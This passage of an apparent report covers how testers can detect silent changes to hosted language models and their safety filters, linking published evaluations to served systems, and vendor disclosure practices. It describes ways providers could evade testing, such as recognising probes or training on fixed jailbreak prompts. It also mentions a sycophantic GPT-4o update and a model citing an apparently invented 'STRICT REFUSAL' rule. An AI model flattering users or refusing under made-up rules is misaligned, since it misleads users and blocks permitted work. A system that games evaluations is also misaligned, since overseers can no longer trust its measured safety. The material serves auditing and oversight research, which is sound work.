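LT is especially likely to miss such changes because it requests a single token, which gives an output classifier almost nothing to classify. The lack of flags on OpenAI's endpoints therefore does not rule out changes to OpenAI's filters. DiFR can also miss these changes when its prompts are harmless, even though it checks the model's calculations closely.

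### Pairing a detector with a safety battery

A tester can use a cheap detector to decide when to run the safety battery, while also running the battery on a schedule to catch changes that the detector misses:

1. At the start, the tester runs the battery twice and collects the detector's baseline on the same day, so that both describe the same system.
2. The detector runs every hour. LT is the cheapest choice if the endpoint returns log-probabilities, and B3IT is the next cheapest if it accepts temperature 0.
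3. After an alarm, the tester repeats the detector's test with new responses. If the difference persists, the tester runs the battery that day on both the endpoint and the open-weight control, and again a few days later in case the vendor is rolling out the change in stages.
4. The tester also runs the battery once a month, whether or not there has been an alarm.

If alarms came at the average rate LT found and each led to one extra batch, there would be about 13 extra batches a year. At roughly $2 each, they would cost about $27 a year, compared with about $770 for a daily battery. The control, the repeat batches and the extra runs needed to correct for repeated testing would add to this cost.

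Since a false alarm costs only a few dollars, the tester can use a lower threshold than LT's 12 standard deviations. A lower threshold wouldn't work on an endpoint like DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2, where almost every check triggered an alarm. There, the tester should run the battery only on schedule.

The detector also helps to date a change. If two monthly batteries show that robustness fell during May, and LT raised its only alarm on 12 May, that is the obvious date to look up in the vendor's changelog. A filter change on another day could still have caused the drop.

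Any claim about robustness should rest on the battery:

| Detector | Safety battery | What the tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Success rate changed | The system changed, and so did its resistance to these attacks. One change may have caused both. |
| Alarm | No significant change | The system changed. Any effect on these attacks was probably smaller than the equivalence bound. |
| No alarm | Success rate changed | Resistance to these attacks changed. A filter is a likely cause if the control stayed the same. |
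| No alarm | No significant change | Neither test found a change. Small changes and changes that affect other attacks remain possible. |

### Providers that recognise the probes

These tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to recognise, so a provider could keep sending those requests to the old system while everyone else gets the new one, or return stored log-probabilities from the old system. LT's developers point out that doing either could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone found out.

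Providers can unintentionally interfere with a test. Fireworks AI told customers in 2024 that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. A stored answer can make an endpoint look unchanged after an update. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices above, this minimum would raise LT's yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

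A provider could also treat temperature 0 differently from other settings. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could run the correct model only at temperature 0, where DiFR needs no seed, and a cheaper one at other temperatures. Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than just above it. They suspect that the serving software has special rules for 0, so this difference is not evidence of cheating. A tester should still run some checks at the temperature customers use.

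A provider could also send only a small share of requests to the altered system. If that share is 10%, the total variation distance is a tenth as large, and an MMD-based test needs roughly 100 times as many responses. The rank-based uniformity test makes selective treatment harder because it sends ordinary user prompts once each. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes the most revealing prompts.

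The safety battery is even easier to recognise than the detector, since it repeats the same harmful prompts every month. To check whether a provider has blocked or trained on those exact prompts, the tester can write a large pool of attacks at the start and divide it at random into a fixed set and several reserve sets. Each month, the tester sends the fixed set and one reserve set that the provider has never seen. If the fixed attacks succeed less often over time while the reserve attacks keep working, the provider has probably blocked or trained on the fixed prompts without correcting the underlying weakness. The reserve comparison needs more prompts because differences between the sets don't cancel out as they do when the same prompts are repeated.

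## Linking a published safety evaluation to the system being served

Most customers don't run a battery of safety tests every month and rely instead on the vendor's published evaluation, usually in a document called a system card. That evaluation is useful to them only if the vendor tested the same system that now answers their requests.

A checkable link between the two is a chain of custody. The phrase comes from criminal law, where investigators record everyone who handles a piece of evidence so that a court can tell whether the knife in the courtroom is the one from the scene. For a hosted model, the chain has three parts:

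- The evaluation names the exact snapshot that the vendor tested, under an identifier that customers can call.
- The API returns an identifier with each response.
- Someone outside the company can check that the system behind the returned identifier matches the one in the evaluation.

### What a returned name establishes

The vendor supplies both the name in the system card and the name in the response, so the two will still match if the vendor loosens a safety classifier without changing the name.

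*The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to the same Gemini alias. Both returned the same version string, but about one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule. The author had verified that the system prompt contained no such rule. The model may have invented it, or a hidden layer may have added it, and a customer can't tell which. With a sample of 100, the author claims only to have shown that such differences exist.

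Returned model names are still worth saving. Claude Fable 5 passes some flagged requests to a fallback model, and *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, logged which model handled each request. The fallback handled 29.9% of the requests and answered at least once in 27.6% of the 801 trials. Anthropic's system card reports fallback use in 20.9% of trials on the same benchmark. Different test conditions may explain the gap, but anyone who relied on the card would have underestimated how often the fallback answered.

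Backend fingerprints can also support a vendor's statement about which snapshot an alias points to. Ristea and Mavroudis found that 121 of the 129 fingerprints they collected under `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` also appeared under `gpt-4o`. The May 2024 snapshot shared no fingerprints with any other name. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that `gpt-4o` pointed to the August snapshot, though OpenAI also supplies the fingerprints.

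### What nine vendors publish

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how much of the chain exists. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as versioning, changelogs and safety evaluations. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, using only public documents and ordinary API access.

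| What the vendor provides | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names a fixed, callable snapshot | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match a response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
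| A content policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these vendors test their models and publish the results, but don't connect the results to the product. Eight vendors keep a changelog, but only three describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper's scores give three, but its text gives four), and only two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven vendors that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

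Anthropic is the only vendor that names the snapshot it evaluated. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give this only partial credit, because some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those scores are a sensible basis for a cautious estimate of what a model could do, but they do not measure the product that customers use.

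Whether Anthropic also deserves a zero on matching responses to evaluations depends on the definition. Under the Scorecard's written rule, an outsider must be able to connect the model in the API to a specific evaluation using public information. Anthropic arguably passes, since its identifiers are fixed and the card covers the released snapshot. In their analysis, however, Abraham and Bucknall ask for proof that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the same ones that were evaluated. No vendor offers that, so the zero is justified under this stricter standard.

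One person scored all the vendors. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores, but did not score the vendors independently. Some errors probably remain. The paper gives `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, although Anthropic documents it as a snapshot and the paper later explains Anthropic's undated names correctly. The scores measure only what outsiders can see, so a vendor with excellent but unpublished internal records could still score low.

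*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a similar audit of seven developers and six hosting companies. The audit checked whether each company provided a versioned evaluation, a version identifier in the API, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow an earlier safety claim. None of the 13 companies provided all three. Both audits were based on public documentation, probably including many of the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be.

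The ICML paper also describes four small probes of deployed systems. One examined responses that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, a third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth sent the same prompts repeatedly over 30 days under deterministic settings. Behaviour varied across response types, endpoints, languages and time, but the paper does not attribute the variation to a particular mechanism, because no public record ties these deployments to an evaluated version. Batching alone can change responses at temperature 0, so variation over 30 days doesn't necessarily mean that a vendor updated anything.

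### An auditor with the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, under names such as `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced which scores.

Suppose an auditor runs one category of the card's tests on `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and gets a lower safety score than the card reports. OpenAI may have evaluated a different snapshot, it may have changed a filter since, or the auditor's judge may be stricter than OpenAI's. The auditor can investigate the judge but has no public record to tell the other two explanations apart. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service rather than to a specific version, so the auditor also can't establish which policy was in force when OpenAI ran its tests.

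Adding the snapshot's identifier to the card would take almost no effort and would supply the first part of the link between the evaluation and the system being served. The auditor would still need a way to check that the filters had not changed.

### Ten releases called deepseek-chat

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024, and according to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek documented ten releases under that name over the next nineteen months. An undated jailbreak result for `deepseek-chat` could therefore describe any of those ten releases.

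In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) pointed the name to its new V4-Flash model and announced that it would retire the name on 24 July. Customers were to call the more specific-looking `deepseek-v4-flash` instead, but DeepSeek later upgraded the V4-Flash API to V4-Flash-0731. This version has the same architecture and size but new post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. An evaluation of the April version may therefore be a poor guide to the later version's refusals.

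The upgrade did not reach DeepSeek's app or website, so results from the app and the API could differ from that day on. A November entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes the app as the model combined with web search, file input, safety components and other features. The same entry refers to the API model as `deepseek-flash`, without a version number.

These updates aren't silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek published them. A tester who recorded the date of each run can look up which release was being served. The alias causes the most trouble when a paper gives only a model name and a publication date.

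### The same model through another company

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. They found four ways in which one model name can lead to different systems or different lifetimes:

- Azure applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter.
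- Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a stated 4-bit number format. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format.
- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer.
- Cohere retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026.

The Azure difference matters most for jailbreak tests, because an attack that succeeds through OpenAI might fail through Azure even if the weights are identical. The longer lifetimes can be useful. After Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, a researcher could still repeat an old test of it on Bedrock until 10 September, provided that the two hosts were similar enough for the purpose.

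### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outside testing could fill some of these gaps, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors restrict it in their terms of service. Cohere forbids using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid using theirs to develop competing products, which could be read to cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

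It seems too broad to count both kinds of clause as a restriction. A university group that measures refusals isn't building a competitor, and many researchers have published jailbreak tests of these vendors' models. The risk is greater for a company that sells its own models. In July 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns.

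Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and others working in the public interest. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the vendor within a set period. The timing of that notice would matter, since a vendor that knows about a test in advance could treat the tester's requests differently.

### Hashes and signed responses

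A host can do more than return a name. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and lets customers call old deployments by their hashes. If Replicate changes the deployed files, the hash changes. The Scorecard gives Replicate 3 out of 4 for transparency, the same as five other hosts, so the scores don't reflect this advantage.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served system is bit-for-bit the same. This slightly overstates what an evaluator who can only send requests can verify, because they still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes. The hash does protect against accidental confusion about versions, which is probably the more common problem.

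Special hardware could reduce how much customers need to trust the vendor. Ristea and Mavroudis describe cryptographic attestation, in which the vendor runs the model inside a protected area of the processor and commits to its weights and settings at start-up. The hardware then certifies a key used to sign each response, and the customer can check the signature without seeing the weights. Changing any of the committed weights or settings produces a different attestation report.

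This would supply the missing third part of the chain, but only with the vendor's cooperation. It also fails if the vendor controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the necessary key management doesn't yet exist for AI services. Outsiders can instead test behaviour repeatedly, which can reveal a change but can't prove that two systems are identical.

### Attaching a claim to its conditions

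Ristea and Mavroudis also propose a standard for individual safety claims. Let r(i; c) again be the system that name i refers to in context c, and let C be the set of contexts (times, users, regions and servers) in which someone wants to use the claim. The claim is bound if r(i; c) is the same system for every c in C. Otherwise it is unbound, and a reader can't tell which system it describes, even if the original measurement was correct.

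A hypothetical evaluation might claim that `model-x` resists 95% of a set of attacks. A version bound to the test conditions might read: "Between 3 and 5 March, through the vendor's own API, from one US account and with the attached system prompt, `model-x` resisted 133 of 140 attacks." This version is easier to defend because it covers only three days and one account. To apply the result in June, a customer would need either evidence that the system has stayed the same since March or a new test.

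The problem with a safety claim that isn't tied to a specific version of a model is clearest after an incident. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States intervened. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

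The standard doesn't specify what counts as the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis treat resolution as unstable only if the configurations differ materially, but they don't define a material difference. An attestation report would change whether the provider applied a harmless software patch or removed a safety filter. Separate hashes for the weights, system prompt and classifiers would let a reader see which part had changed.

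Journals and conferences could require some of this record without waiting for vendors. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers whose main claims depend on hosted models include a small set of probes, such as tests of refusals and tool calls, along with machine-readable details of where the results came from. Later researchers could rerun the probes before trying to reproduce the main result.

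### Deciding when an update needs a new evaluation

Vendors can't repeat a full safety evaluation after every small edit, so a disclosure rule has to separate the edits that matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in refusals on a fixed safety battery, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
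| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar part | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger looks the most practical. A vendor knows when it has edited a classifier and needs no statistics to report it. The trigger also covers filter changes that tests with harmless prompts would miss. However, a vendor may change some part of a large service every day, and customers would struggle to find an important entry in a long log.

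The other two triggers depend on numbers that nobody has agreed on. Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. If a regulator required a new evaluation whenever an update raised the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, a vendor would need about 1,050 independent runs before the update and 1,050 after it to detect a rise from 5% to 8% with 80% power. The vendor could also raise the rate by 2 points in each of five updates, or 10 points in total, without triggering an evaluation. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, instead of the version just before it, would catch this cumulative rise.

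A vendor could also tune its system to a known set of test prompts while the system's behaviour on other prompts got worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the test prompts or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether the model will stay aligned after further training. Two models could give the same answers today and react differently to the same update. Excellent results for the old version therefore don't guarantee good results for the new one, even if the vendor believes the update is small, so there is reason to test again after an update.

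### Why vendors change safeguards quickly

Vendors have good reasons to act before a long evaluation is complete. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because leaving it up would have prolonged the harm. Anthropic adjusted the classifiers for Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate requests. New jailbreaks also spread fast, and delaying a filter for weeks to get approval leaves customers exposed.

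*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a filtering system for language models. The system's developers wanted to release urgent fixes without waiting for lengthy and expensive quality checks on its attack detectors. They add each new version of a detector beside the old one, which they leave unchanged, and a router sends each customer's requests to the appropriate version. They can then try the new version on real traffic, move customers over gradually and switch back at once if something goes wrong.

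With that design, a vendor can update a filter quickly and still keep precise records, because each version stays fixed and the vendor can report which one handled a request. But vendors may want to withhold detail, since announcing that a filter now catches one kind of encoding could prompt attackers to try another. A version number and a date would give an attacker very little but would help a tester decide when to rerun a battery of tests. Abraham and Bucknall also expect vendors to resist precise rules because of compliance costs, exposure to audits and loss of flexibility.

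### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers can comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, but they may choose to demonstrate compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to documenting each model and keeping the documentation up to date, so they can't leave old documentation in place indefinitely after changing a model. Signatories also commit to giving relevant information to companies that plan to build the model into their own products.

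The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most far-reaching models. Signatories recognise that evaluation is integral to a model's whole lifecycle and that they should continuously assess whether their safeguards work. On a natural reading, a vendor that loosens a safety classifier should assess the effect, though that duty does not include telling customers about the change.

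Abraham and Bucknall mainly criticize the European rules for often relying on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining them. The Commission has suggested a threshold for substantial modification based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Changing a system prompt or loosening a filter takes almost no computing power, so either could weaken a model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold.

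The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information about a model and access to it, or order a recall. It could therefore ask a vendor which snapshot, system prompt and filters produced a published safety score, and which ones are in service. Customers and independent researchers still can't make that comparison themselves.
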